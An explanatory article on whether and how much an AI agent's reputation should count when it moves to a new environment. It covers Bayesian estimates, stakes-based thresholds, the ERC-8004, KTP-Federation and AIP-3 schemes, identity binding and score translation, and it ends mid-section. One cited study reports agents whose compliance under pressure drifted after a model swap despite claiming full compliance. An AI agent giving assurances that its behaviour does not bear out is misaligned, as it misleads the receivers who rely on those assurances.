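# Carrying an AI agent's reputation from one environment to another: when it should count and how much

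## What it means for reputation to cross a boundary

Reputation portability means letting the record an AI agent has built in one setting count in another. An AI agent is a program, usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out tasks for people or other programs with little supervision. Agents work on marketplaces, inside companies and over blockchain networks, and the people who run those places often keep a record of how each agent has performed. That record normally stays where it was made. When the agent's operator, the person or firm responsible for running it, takes it somewhere new, the people in charge there have to decide whether the old record counts, how much and for how long. Banks face a similar problem with immigrants whose credit histories are held in another country.

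In this example, a code-review agent, which reads proposed changes to software and points out faults, has completed 47 tasks and failed 3 in its present marketplace. Its operator now applies to a second environment, where newcomers succeed at 60% of the tasks they get. The task counts come from the sample record in AIGEN Protocol's *AIP-3* (2026), a draft format for carrying agents' ratings from one server to another. The sample also lists one disputed task, which the example leaves out. Counting it as a failure would lower the agent's success rate from 94% to 92%.

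### Reputation, trust and the parties

An *environment* is a marketplace, organisation or network with its own tasks, rules and way of scoring agents. The *issuer* is the party in the old environment that computes and signs the agent's record, and the *receiver* is the party in the new one that decides how much weight to give the record. An *attestation* is the issuer's signed statement about the record. A valid signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show whether the 47 tasks were difficult or took place at all.

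*Reputation* is the record of the agent's conduct that others can read. A *trust score* is a number that someone computes from that record and uses to decide what the agent may do. In the AIP-3 sample, the record is 47 completions and 3 failures, and the score is an Elo rating of 1420, on the kind of scale used to rank chess players.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind distinguish reputation from trust. They define reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, while trust is private to the client who delegates the task and varies with the context. An agent with an excellent reputation can therefore still fall short of what a client requires for a high-stakes job. The paper uses "trust" both for the client's degree of belief that the agent will do the task as intended and for the threshold that belief must reach.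 It helps to separate these two meanings because new evidence changes the client's belief, while the threshold depends on the stakes.

On this view, only reputation can cross a boundary. The fifty code reviews are the same everywhere, but a receiver that maintains payment software has good reason to respond to them differently from one that maintains a hobby project. The response can also be a matter of degree. Tomašev and colleagues describe graduated authority, under which an agent with little trust works under spending caps and compulsory oversight, while a well-regarded one works with little intervention.

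### Ignoring the record, accepting it or discounting it

A receiver can ignore the old record, accept it whole, or count it at a discount.

If an environment ignores an agent's record from elsewhere, a good agent has to start again. AIGEN Protocol describes an agent that has completed 200 tasks on one server but has no standing on the next. Ignoring records also helps bad agents. *KTP-Federation* (Perkins, 2025), a draft scheme for environments that agree to honour each other's records, describes "zone hopping", in which a bad actor moves on to escape the consequences of its conduct. A receiver that ignores a history of 3 successes and 47 failures gives that agent the same 60% starting estimate as any other newcomer.

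Accepting the whole record means treating fifty reviews for other clients, under other rules, as though the receiver had observed them. That lets in agents whose records rest on easy tasks, lenient grading or reviews by friends. A discount can avoid both this error and the opposite one of ignoring the record, but only if someone has a basis for setting it. If the discount is too small or too large, one of the two errors returns.

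Operators, unlike receivers, want good records to travel and bad ones to stay behind, and they usually choose what to present. The AIP-3 draft forbids servers to demand a record and lets an operator who prefers privacy use a new address on each network and start there without a history. A missing record may therefore mean a new agent, a private operator or something to hide. The 60% figure already averages over all three, but it holds only while their proportions stay the same. Once a receiver begins to honour good records, the operators who have them will show them. The applicants without records will then be worse on average, and the receiver will have to measure the figure again.

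Issuers have reasons both to export records and to withhold them. Exporting attracts operators, who will prefer a marketplace where their work earns them a record they can use elsewhere. But an agent that can take its record along can leave more easily, so withholding records is a simple way to keep good agents. Exporting also lets rivals benefit from the issuer's screening without bearing the failures of the newcomers who turned out badly. If an exported record proves wrong, the receiver may blame the issuer or make a claim against it.

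Issuers may also refuse for a more respectable reason, which is confidentiality. Tomašev and colleagues point to privacy law, trade secrets in an agent's intermediate work, and middlemen who don't want to reveal their suppliers to their clients. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026), a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, raises the same worry about public ledgers, where anyone can see a permanent list of who worked for whom. An issuer's refusal is therefore weak evidence against the agent.

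The receiver wants an accurate estimate without spending much time or money. It has seen none of the agent's earlier work, and it or its clients will bear the loss if the agent fails. All its information comes from parties with a stake in the estimate.

### An estimate and a bar

A simple model shows what is at stake in the choice. The receiver begins with its knowledge of newcomers, who succeed 60% of the time, and writes this down as 6 imagined successes and 4 imagined failures. It then adds real observations to the imagined ones. After s successes and f failures, the estimated chance that the agent succeeds at its next task is

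(6 + s) / (10 + s + f).

Statisticians call this the beta model, after the beta distribution, which describes how plausible each success rate is. With no observations, the estimate is 6/10, or 0.6. If the receiver counts the old record in full, the estimate is (6 + 47) / (10 + 50) = 53/60, or about 0.88. That is below the agent's own success rate of 94% because the ten imagined tasks pull the estimate towards the ordinary newcomer's rate.

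The threshold comes from the stakes. Let G be what the receiver gains from a success and L what it loses from a failure. An agent that succeeds with probability p brings in pG − (1 − p)L per task on average, and this is positive when

p > L / (G + L).

With G = 1 and L = 4, a missed fault loses four times what a sound review gains, and the bar is 0.8. Whether the receiver admits the agent then depends only on how it treats the old record. If it ignores the record, its estimate is 0.6 and it would expect to lose 1 unit per task, so it refuses. If it counts the record in full, its estimate is 0.88 and it expects to gain about 0.42 per task, so it admits the agent.

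The same calculation gives the loss from each error. If the agent would perform at 94% in the new environment, as it did in the old one, refusing it forgoes 0.70 per task. If it would perform like an ordinary newcomer, admitting it loses 1.00 per task.

The receiver needs to inquire into the old record only if it could change the decision. That happens when the chance of success it requires for admission lies between 0.6 and 0.88, which means that a failure does between 1.5 and about 7.6 times as much harm as a success does good. Below that range, the receiver should admit newcomers whatever their record. Above it, a record of fifty tasks with 94% success is not enough for admission, even if the receiver takes it at face value.

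Starting without a reputation is a burden for a good agent. Ten local successes in a row bring the estimate to 16/20, which only equals the bar, so the agent needs an eleventh to exceed it. An agent that succeeds 94% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding eleven times in a row, and each failure adds four successes to the requirement. A receiver that applies the rule strictly also gives the agent no tasks, so the agent can never earn those successes. The rule is based only on the average result of the next task and puts no value on what the receiver would learn by watching. A receiver that can stop after a few bad reviews has reason to take more risk than the formula allows.

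Using ten imagined tasks rather than a hundred reflects how much newcomers differ from one another. Six imagined successes and four failures imply that newcomers' true success rates spread around 60% with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so roughly one in twelve has a rate above 80%. If past newcomers had performed more alike, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, 60 imagined successes and 40 failures would describe them better. The old record, counted in full, would then raise the estimate only to 107/150, or 0.71, which is below 80%, and the agent would not be admitted. A receiver with records of a few dozen past newcomers can check which description fits better. Without such records, the receiver has to guess, and that guess can determine whether the agent is admitted.

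The model assumes that all tasks are equally hard, that their outcomes are independent, that the agent's success rate is fixed, and that somebody notices the failures. Including the fifty outside tasks also requires assuming that they resemble tasks in the new environment closely enough to be counted together.

### Three designs for carrying a record

Three written schemes for moving an agent's reputation differ in who keeps the record and who turns it into a score. Only one is widely used.

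ERC-8004 is a standard for Ethereum, a public blockchain, which is a ledger that many independent computers maintain in common. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, published the first version in August 2025, with the label "Draft". According to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*, the authors come from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google, and the standard handles neither payments nor pricing. It defines three registries:

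- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token. Whoever holds the token owns the entry, which links to a file that describes the agent and how to reach it.
- The reputation registry holds feedback from clients.
- The validation registry is for independent checks, for example by someone who re-runs the job and forfeits money for a wrong verdict.

ERC-8004's feedback rules changed before launch. An intermediate revision on Ethereum's proposals site let clients score agents from 0 to 100, but only after the agent had signed a permission. In the version now running, any account except the agent's registered owner or operator may post feedback, and HODL FM reports that a freer number format, with decimals and negative values, replaced the fixed score. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, date the launch on Ethereum's main network to 29 January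 2026 and observed no validation registry on any main network they studied. Other standards have begun to build on ERC-8004, including Ethereum's ERC-8126, which sets out security checks for agents.

In ERC-8004, nobody fills the issuer's role completely. Clients write the entries, and the contract (the blockchain program that stores them) computes no official reputation. It returns an average over the reviewers and labels that the person asking selects. Ethereum promised that "credibility travels everywhere" in an announcement reproduced in The Merkle's *Ethereum Signals ERC-8004 Mainnet Launch For AI Agents*. What ERC-8004 achieves is more modest, because it lets anyone read the feedback but leaves each receiver to decide what to believe.

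*KTP-Federation* relies on a *federation*, an agreement between institutions to recognise each other's records on stated terms. Chris Perkins of the New Mexico Cyber Intelligence & Threat Response Alliance wrote it as part of a larger scheme, the Kinetic Trust Protocol. The document is version 0.1, from November 2025, and says it has not been submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. The environments, which Perkins calls zones, sign a contract that names the legal entities, an expiry date, audit rights and an arbitrator. The contract also sets a trust factor, a number from 0 to 1 by which the receiving zone multiplies a visiting agent's score. Each zone keeps its own rules, and when it cannot verify a visiting agent's standing, it treats the agent as a stranger but does not block it. A violation in one zone also lowers the agent's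 standing in zones it visited earlier.

AIP-3 is the smallest of the three and the closest to the running example. The maintainers of AIGEN Protocol, a project for servers where clients post paid tasks for agents, published it on 16 May 2026 and had revised it four times by 21 May. The old server signs a short file with the agent's counts and rating, valid for at most 90 days. The new server checks the signature, applies a discount and grants a provisional rating. A local rating replaces it after the agent's third task there or when the file expires. A server gives no credit to files from unknown issuers unless its operator has chosen otherwise.

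Neither draft offers evidence of adoption. Perkins names no organisation that uses KTP-Federation, and the list of trusted issuers in the AIP-3 text has one entry, the project's own server. It is unclear whether anyone else runs either scheme. They are still worth studying as designs because they put explicit numbers on judgements that a receiver would otherwise make intuitively, although neither draft provides a test of whether those numbers are good.

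The schemes also differ in how they treat an issuer that doesn't want to export reputation. Under ERC-8004, an issuer can't withhold feedback because it is already public, but this sacrifices privacy, which ACTA is meant to restore. The sample contract in *KTP-Federation* requires sharing, with daily synchronisation of agents' records and quarterly audits. AIP-3 requires servers that follow it to provide attestations on request, but following it is voluntary, and a marketplace that wants to keep its agents has little reason to adopt it.

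### The data on ERC-8004

ERC-8004 runs in public, so outsiders can examine its reputation records. In June 2026, Xiong and colleagues published the first study to cover several chains. They collected every identity and reputation event from the start of the protocol to 13 May 2026 on the three chains with the most registrations and feedback: Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. The data cover 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback records.

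| Chain | Feedback records | Agents with feedback | Reviewer accounts | Records per rated agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 3,058 | 1,559 | 618 | 2.0 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 29,444 | 4,310 | 76 | 6.8 |
| Base | 122,798 | 28,592 | 3,073 | 4.3 |

The researchers also fetched the files that the entries link to and the records of payments made through x402, a protocol that programs use to pay each other over the web. This let them check whether a registered agent had a working description and a service to offer, and whether a piece of feedback cited any payment or task. They traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer account to find groups of reviewers with a common source of funds, and they compared the scores of agents registered on more than one chain. They concluded that the reputation registry, as deployed, cannot serve as a trust signal.

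The study has no independent measure of whether a well-reviewed agent did good work, because agents work off the chain, where the researchers could not see them. Base supplies almost four-fifths of the feedback, so any figure pooled over the three chains mostly describes Base. The registry has also kept growing. ASPERN, a commercial dashboard, showed 941,317 ERC-8004 registrations in October 2026, but it is unclear which networks that count includes, so the difference from 173,473 does not measure growth.

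Most of the records are also short. Agents with any feedback on BNB Smart Chain, where the average is highest, have about seven entries each. If all seven reported successes and a receiver counted every one in full, the estimate for such an agent would rise from 0.6 to 13/17, or 0.76, still below the bar of 0.8. The code-review agent has a record of fifty tasks, far more evidence than the typical agent on these registries could show.

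## Check whose record it is

Before the receiver considers what the code-review agent's fifty tasks measured, it has to confirm that the record belongs to the applicant. The applicant may not control the identity named on the record, or it may control that identity but now use it for a different system than the one that did the work.

The receiver can easily test whether the applicant controls the identity, which is usually an account that only the holder of a secret cryptographic key can use. The receiver sends a random message, the applicant signs it with the key, and the receiver checks the signature. The message is new each time so that nobody can reuse an old signature. AIGEN Protocol's AIP-3 draft allows but doesn't require the old server to demand this proof before issuing an attestation, so the receiver should run the test itself.

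A correct signature shows who holds the key, but nothing about the system using it. According to *Binding Agent ID* (2025), a proposal for tying agents to their users and code, authentication by key guarantees neither the operator's real identity nor the integrity of the code. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, give the example of a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model. The supplier's certificate remains valid and its service stays up, even though it no longer runs the system that was audited.

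### What can change under one key

An agent can keep the same key even if its operator replaces the underlying model, rewrites its instructions, gives it other tools or edits its memory. It can also keep the key if the operator hands it over to someone else to run or the owner sells it.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested how an agent's behaviour changes when an operator replaces its model and keeps everything else, in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They gave three models from different developers the same persona, rules and memory of three occasions when the agent had resisted pressure to cut corners. They asked each model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, had it choose an action in a workplace scenario, and then challenged its choice. A separate model scored the answers. Because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run,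 the researchers repeated each configuration in a fresh session and counted a difference between models as drift only if it exceeded that variation.

In 5,760 runs across 12 regulated fields, some model replacements significantly changed the agent's compliance and others did not. Every model had claimed full compliance beforehand, so a receiver that only asked the agent about its commitments would have missed the change. The shared persona and memory greatly improved compliance with one model and barely changed it with the other two.

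These results concern compliance under pressure, and skill at code review may survive a replacement better or worse. They are also a weaker guide to upgrades within one model family. But Kang and colleagues cite Chen and others, who found substantial changes in behaviour between successive versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also cite Goyal and Ray, who found that changing an agent's model shifted its accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points when its memory consisted of compressed natural-language notes, while memory in a fixed format transferred reliably. A 13-point fall would take the code-review agent from 94% to 81%, barely above the 80% bar.

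*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) instead defines an agent as its identity, memory and executable code, which can survive a new model or server if the move is authorised and the agent's state is transferred intact. This definition suits a user with an unfinished task, who wants the new system to have a record of what the old one promised. But a receiver wants to predict how well the agent will work, and an agent that retains its memory of all fifty reviews may still do the next one worse. After an upgrade, the operator should remain answerable for the three failures, but the 94% success rate needs new evidence.

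Reversing a change may not restore the old agent either. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a small experiment with GPT-4.1-mini in which the experimenter rewrote the agent's self-description, changing it from careful to quick and decisive. The agent then built up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. When the experimenter restored the original description but kept the memories, the quick, decisive style persisted.

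The table applies these findings to the receiver's decision. The treatments are judgements, and nobody has tested them as rules.

| Change under the same key | What the receiver should do with the record |
|---|---|
| Underlying model | Suspend the success rate until a retest supports it |
| Instructions | Leave the record after a change of wording; reduce it if the agent now checks different things or applies another standard; void it if the agent has a new job |
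| Tools | Leave the record for work with the old tools; give no credit for new powers |
| Memory | Leave the record if memory has grown in the ordinary way; reduce it if someone has wiped, replaced or imported memory |
| Operator | Reduce the success rate; give no credit for the previous operator's honesty or care |
| Owner | Void the record until the new owner comes forward and shows what has stayed the same |

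A change of tools needs particular care because tools determine how much damage an agent can do. The record of an agent that could only comment on code doesn't show how it would behave if it could change the code. A change of owner calls for the most caution because a new owner can make all the other changes at once.

Voiding a record should remove only the credit. If an upgrade also erased failures, an operator could clear a bad history by changing a version number, which is even easier than taking a new identity.

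### Who or what should hold the reputation

If reputation belongs to the developer that built the agent, the receiver can draw on results from many customers, and the developer can't easily escape a bad reputation. But a careless operator then gets credit for other operators' careful use of the same product, and the careless operator's failures count against the others.

A model's reputation draws on even more evidence, since thousands of agents may run on the same model, but it doesn't cover anything the operator adds. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, locates most identity-related weaknesses in the configured agent, where an attacker can tamper with instructions, steal credentials or misuse tools without touching the model. The receiver may also be unable to confirm which model the agent runs on. A model card, the developer's published description of a model,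 doesn't cryptographically prove that the operator is running that model.

The operator is the party that can correct faults and pay compensation. In *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026) therefore argue that a receiver should be able to tie an agent to an accountable owner or operator as well as to a key. But an operator may run an excellent code reviewer and a poor trading agent, and a single reputation for the operator would average the two. Linking agents to the people behind them also reduces their privacy. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) warns that different services could combine what they know about one person's agents and infer that person's plans, medical needs or job search.

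The single deployment, meaning one configured agent in operation, is closest to the system that did the work. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances, such as one chat session with the model Claude 3, that also lead to information about the wider class, much as a particular Boeing 747's identifier leads to information about other 747s. But each instance has little history on which to base a reputation. If an operator runs a hundred copies of the code reviewer, each copy may have done only a few of the reviews.

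*Binding Agent ID* proposes a still narrower unit, the program file, with a cryptographic proof that this exact program ran. This prevents an operator from substituting other code unnoticed. But every small fix to the program then creates a new identity, and if the program calls a model over the network, the provider can change the model without changing the identity.

Standards bodies haven't settled the matter. Flanagan attended the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) meeting in San Francisco in November 2026, where the working groups on delegated access and on the identity of running software held a joint session. Participants discussed how loosely existing standards distinguish a piece of software from one running instance of it. The distinction becomes pressing when an agent creates a subagent for part of a job, because the service at the other end has to decide what it needs to know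 about each.

If a record names both the model version and the operator, a receiver can use both, judging skill from results under the current version and honesty from the operator's whole history. *AICID* (2026), a proposal for identifying AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, requires each entry to list the base model, its version and the human operator. AIP-3's sample record lists no model or version. To keep such details current, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on developers to announce material changes to a model, such as further training, and treats those changes as a reason to attest the agent again. It also recommends credentials that expire and that the agent cannot transfer.

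### Identities on ERC-8004

Under ERC-8004, the holder of an identity token can easily sell it or give it away. A transfer clears the payment address, and the new owner must prove control of any other account it wants to use for payments. These rules protect payments, but the feedback stays with the entry, so a buyer acquires the seller's reviews.

An identity can be transferred without being sold. Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with the platform Nookplot had received 6,975 identities at registration and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Another platform, Execution Market, passed on 125 of its 194. Both platforms appear to have been registering agents for their users. The receiver should compare the date of the transfer with the dates of the reviews. A transfer before the first review matters little, but if it came after the last one, the present holder earned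 none of the reviews.

Links between blockchains are weaker still. An agent's registration file can list its identities on other chains, but nobody verifies the list. Only 629 of the 173,473 registered agents, or 0.4%, declare identities on two or more main networks. Of those, 266 name BNB Smart Chain and Base, and 197 name those two and Ethereum. Xiong and colleagues want a verifiable link between identities before anyone carries reputation between chains, because a good record could otherwise be credited to an unrelated agent.

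For most registrations, it's unclear whether any agent exists. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base have a valid registration file that declares at least one service endpoint, an address where clients can reach the agent. The study's abstract calls these endpoints live, but the study counts any endpoint declared in a valid file. On Ethereum, 53% of registrations don't link to a file at all. Xiong and colleagues recommend adopting a standard test of whether an agent is active and giving no reputation to identities that fail it.

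### How current proposals tie a record to an agent

The Agent Name Service ties an agent to an internet domain. A registration authority first checks that the applicant controls the domain. It then arranges two certificates, one for the permanent domain and one for a name that includes the software version, such as v1.0.0, and enters the registration in a transparency log, a public list where operators can add entries but not remove them. Each change to the software requires a new version number, a new version certificate and a new log entry that points back to the previous one.

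A receiver can therefore follow an agent's history across versions and see where each one begins and ends. The authority also rechecks control of the domain at each renewal and new version. If a different provider registers a version under a domain already in use, the authority must revoke the earlier registration. This detects many sales, but the provider on file is whoever controls the domain and may not have written the software. An optional field for a company's international identifier can connect agents that one firm runs under several domains.

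The log shows which version the operator declared and when, but not which version is running, so a supplier can update its model unnoticed if it doesn't register the change. Courtney and colleagues include a monitor, but it compares only the agent's public records with the log. Two accounts from GoDaddy, the domain company that has built a registry for the scheme, differ on when an old version loses its certificate. *Building trust at internet scale* describes immediate revocation, while *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* allows clients 24 to 72 hours to switch to the new version. While both versions are valid, a review needs to name the version it concerns. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, the project's home page, still describes the specifications as drafts and leaves each application to decide what an identified agent may do.

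Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, grades how well an agent's identity has been established. The document, known as AGTP-TRUST, is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the IETF and that lapses after six months. It has three tiers:

- Tier 1 agents have passed one of three checks. The registering party proves control of a domain, or the registrar enters the agent's founding document in a transparency log, or the party proves control of both a domain and a blockchain address.
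- Tier 2 agents claim to belong to an organisation without proof and must carry a warning.
- Tier 3 agents are experimental and must stay out of production.

The tier is separate from the agent's trust score. In Hood's example, a Tier 1 agent scores 0.30 out of 1 and a Tier 2 agent scores 0.85. The three Tier 1 checks establish different things, though the draft treats them as equally strong. A log entry shows that a registrar recorded the agent, and whoever registered it need not control a domain. A tier written in the agent's identity document also overrides the tier in its founding document. A receiver should therefore check the evidence behind a Tier 1 label. The draft doesn't yet explain how to withdraw Tier 1 status when an agent's operator loses the domain.

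AIP-3 requires less. Its attestation names one blockchain address and may list aliases on other chains. The agent asserts these aliases itself, and each receiving server can choose whether to accept them. Signatures from both the named address and an alias would rule out a claim to a stranger's account, but they would not show that the same agent controls both, because two people who had agreed to share one good record could also produce them.

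### A check after a model upgrade

The receiver can go through the following steps before it gives any weight to an old record.

1. Send a new random message for signature to the address on the record and to every alias that the applicant wants to count.
2. Find out who owns and operates the agent now, and whether either has changed since the first task on the record.
3. Ask for dated versions of the model, instructions, tools and memory, and treat anything the operator won't disclose as changed.
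4. Credit past successes only to the version that earned them, or to a later one that has passed a retest. Keep failures on the operator's history.
5. Run the retest on unfamiliar tasks and score the agent's actions, not its assurances.

Suppose the code-review agent's operator moved it to a new model after the fiftieth task and changed nothing else. The operator still passes the signature test, and the owner is the same. The AIP-3 file has no field for the model, so the receiver learns of the change only by asking.

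If the upgrade didn't change the agent's performance, the estimate from the full record is still 0.88. If the old record is no longer relevant, the estimate is 0.60. A receiver that gives the first case probability q has an overall estimate of 0.88q + 0.60(1 − q), which exceeds the bar of 0.8 only when q is above about 0.71. Kang and colleagues' mixed results don't justify that much confidence without a test.

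The receiver therefore gives the agent 20 past code changes that it hasn't seen and whose faults are known. Suppose these are similar enough to real work to count as observations. Nineteen successes and one failure bring the estimate to (6 + 19) / (10 + 20), or 0.83, so the agent qualifies without its old record. Eighteen successes bring it to exactly 0.80, which is not enough. An agent that still succeeds 94% of the time has about a two-thirds chance of getting at least nineteen right. The chance is about 7% for an agent whose success rate has fallen to 80%, and about 1 in 2,000 for one at 60%.

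The test keeps out poor agents, but it also rejects a third of those that are as good as before. The old record can help some of them. With eighteen successes, an agent's estimate is right at the threshold, so even slight credit for the earlier tasks would raise it above.

Better records could make the retest unnecessary. If the operator had upgraded after the thirtieth task, and the issuer's dated results showed 19 successes and 1 failure since then, those twenty tasks would give the same 0.83, before any discount for the move to a new environment. AIP-3 gives only totals of 47 successes and 3 failures, so the receiver can't separate those twenty tasks from the first thirty.

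## Find out what the score measured

Once the receiver has confirmed that the fifty tasks belong to the applicant, it has to work out what a 94% success rate meant in the marketplace they came from. The same record of 47 completed and 3 failed tasks is ordinary if the average agent there succeeds 95% of the time, but probably among the best if the average is 60%.

Knowing a marketplace's average success rate helps, but that average can be 95% because the tasks are easy or because the marketplace admits only good agents. An agent's 94% success rate is weak evidence of skill if the tasks are easy, but it may be strong evidence if the marketplace is selective.

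### What a single number leaves out

Totals can hide how difficult the tasks were. Suppose 45 of the 50 reviews were routine and five were hard, and the agent got all the routine ones and two of the hard ones right. Its total is 47 out of 50, but a receiver with mostly hard work should expect a success rate closer to two in five.

The rate may also reflect someone else's work. If an agent is right 80% of the time and a human supervisor corrects 70% of its mistakes before delivery, their combined success rate is 94%. A receiver that runs the same agent without a supervisor gets 80%.

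What a score measured depends heavily on who or what assessed the results. The same review can get different results from an automated test, a satisfied client and a security expert. A client may discover a missed fault months later or never, especially when the stakes are low and there is little reason to check.

The score may also omit some tasks. If the issuer left out ten tasks that the agent abandoned, the agent completed 47 of 60, or 78%. Counting those ten as failures lowers the receiver's estimate from 0.88 to 0.76, below the bar of 0.8.

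### Mixed scales on ERC-8004

On ERC-8004, it can be unclear even what kind of quantity a score is. A client posts a number with two free-text tags that describe what it measures. The standard's own examples include star ratings, yes/no answers, percentages, response times and dollar revenues, so the mixture that Xiong and colleagues found is partly intentional. These are some of the tags they examined:

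| Tag | Chain | Records | Values | Apparent scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| review | Ethereum | 19 | 3 to 100, median 4 | 0–5 and 0–100 mixed |
| reachable | Ethereum | 268 | 0 to 65, mostly 1 | Yes/no, with some ratings |
| personality | BNB Smart Chain | 5,309 | 65 to 95 | 0–100 |
| miner-vouch | Base | 957 | Always 1 | Yes/no |
| trade | Base | 2,946 | Always 0 | Yes/no |
| revenues | Base | 732 | 50 to 4,971 | Dollars |

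The middle half of the values under "review" runs from 4 to 86. Nineteen records are a small sample, but two clients using different scales are enough to make an average misleading. If one gives an agent 5 out of 5 and another gives it 80 out of 100, the contract returns an average of 42.5, which looks poor on a 100-point scale even though both clients were pleased.

Averaging only the feedback under one tag keeps dollar revenues apart from star ratings, but it can't separate the two scales used under the tag "review". Reviewers on different chains also use different tags. The common ones concern trust, liveness and quality on Ethereum, personality and knowledge on BNB Smart Chain, and contract and counterparty risk on Base. A client on Base who wants to know about contract risk learns nothing about it from an agent's personality scores on BNB Smart Chain.

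The study also found no significant correlation between an agent's scores on different chains. Mixed scales make this result hard to interpret too, because the agents may perform differently on each chain or the scores may measure different things.

Xiong and colleagues recommend a registry that fixes each tag's unit, its range and whether a higher value is better. The contract could then reject an 86 under a tag with a 0–5 scale. It would still accept a 4 from a client who meant four stars but posted it under a 0–100 tag. A shared scale also wouldn't make clients equally strict, since one may give 80 to work that another would give 60.

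### Translating a score by its position

If the receiver knows how scores are distributed in both environments, it can convert a score from one into the score at the same percentile in the other. The sample attestation in AIGEN Protocol's AIP-3 draft puts the agent at the 84th percentile. The success rates of the receiver's newcomers average 60%, with a standard deviation of about 15 points, so a newcomer at that percentile succeeds about 75% of the time. The agent's 94% therefore converts to about 75%, which is below the 80% bar.

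A percentile depends on who is in the ranking. If the old marketplace ranks thousands of idle registrations, almost any working agent will rank near the top. If it ranks only agents that have survived there for a year, reaching the 84th percentile is a greater achievement than it would be among newcomers.

Gal-Oz, Grinshpoun and Gudes (2010), in *Sharing Reputation Across Virtual Communities*, use averages and spreads in place of ranks. Their conversion keeps the agent the same number of standard deviations above or below the average:

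new score = new average + new spread × (old score − old average) / old spread.

Here "spread" means the standard deviation of scores across agents. Suppose the average score is 95% with a spread of 3 points in the old marketplace, and 60% with a spread of 15 points in the new environment. An old score of 94% is a third of a standard deviation below average, so it becomes 60 − 15/3, or 55%, in the new environment. If the old marketplace had the same average and spread as the new environment, the score would stay at 94%.

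This conversion can magnify luck. If the agent in the marketplace with the 95% average had failed one more of its fifty tasks, it would have scored 92%, one standard deviation below average, and its converted score would have dropped from 55% to 45%. The method also assumes that scores are normally distributed, which success rates near 100% can't be. An agent that scored 94% in a marketplace with an average of 70% and a standard deviation of 8 points would get a converted success rate of 105%.

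Both methods assume that the two groups of agents are equally good overall, and that a higher average score therefore reflects easier tasks or more lenient grading. With this assumption, they can be used even when no agent has worked in both places, but they underrate the old marketplace's agents if it is selective.

A receiver also has to match scores by the qualities they describe, because similar labels can mislead. In an experiment with hotel reviews, Gal-Oz and colleagues matched the "hotel service" rating on Expedia and Hotels.com to a mix of 80% of Booking.com's "staff" score and 20% of its "services" score, because guests who rate service usually have the staff in mind. When they used "services" alone, their predictions of a hotel's full local score were worse than predictions from its five latest local reviews. A receiver that confuses two meanings of "review quality" could likewise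 make better predictions from five local tasks than from a long imported record.

Conversion can't restore detail either. A yes/no record doesn't distinguish a good review from an excellent one, even if the receiver's scale does. Gal-Oz and colleagues lower their confidence in such conversions, to 0.89 when yes/no answers are converted to a five-point scale and to 0.50 for a 100-point scale. They chose the 0.50 themselves and scaled the other values by how much uncertainty each conversion adds.

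### Calibrating on shared agents or shared tasks

If some agents have worked in both environments, the receiver can compare their scores directly instead of assuming that the two groups are equally good. Suppose nine agents average 92% in the old environment and 74% in the new one. The average difference is 18 points, so the code-review agent's 94% becomes 76%.

The number of shared agents needed depends on how much the differences vary from agent to agent. If their standard deviation is 12 points, nine agents give the average difference to within about 4 points and 36 give it to within about 2, so a few dozen are enough for a usable average. But an individual agent's actual score can still differ from its translated score by 12 points or more, however many agents are shared. The shared agents may also be unusual, since operators are more likely to move agents that have done well.

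*Trust Alignment* (Koster, Sabater-Mir and Schorlemmer, 2011) studies this problem for programs that exchange opinions. It defines trust alignment as a program using cases that it and another program have both seen to learn how to translate the other's ratings of cases that only the other has seen. The paper tests several ways of doing this in a simulation where five programs rated the writers of 2,000 invented articles. Each program had its own rating rules, saw articles by only 40% of the writers and could ask the other programs about the rest.

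The simplest method subtracts the average difference between two programs' ratings, as in the example above. A method adapted from Abdul-Rahman and Hailes calculates a separate correction for each rating level, which helps if a rater is generous at the top of the scale and strict at the bottom. The third method uses machine learning and descriptions of the articles, so it can learn, for example, that a rater favours journal articles.

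All three beat both untranslated ratings and no communication. Untranslated ratings helped programs that would otherwise have assumed an arbitrary midpoint for an unknown author, but they were worse than no ratings for programs that would otherwise have assumed the average of the authors they had already judged. The receiver's 60% starting estimate is a similar average, so adopting a foreign score untranslated can be worse than ignoring it.

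The machine-learning method did better than the correction by rating level only once two programs shared about 100 articles, and its advantage grew until they shared about 500. In code review, the equivalent of a shared article could be a single review that both the issuer and the receiver have graded, so a receiver could reach 100 shared cases by grading old work from a handful of agents.

Overlap between environments is hard to find. Gal-Oz and colleagues looked for hotels with at least five ratings on each of four large booking sites and found 19 among roughly 1,000 in London and 27 among about 600 in New York. An even smaller share of agents on ERC-8004 declare identities on more than one network.

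### Learning how an issuer grades

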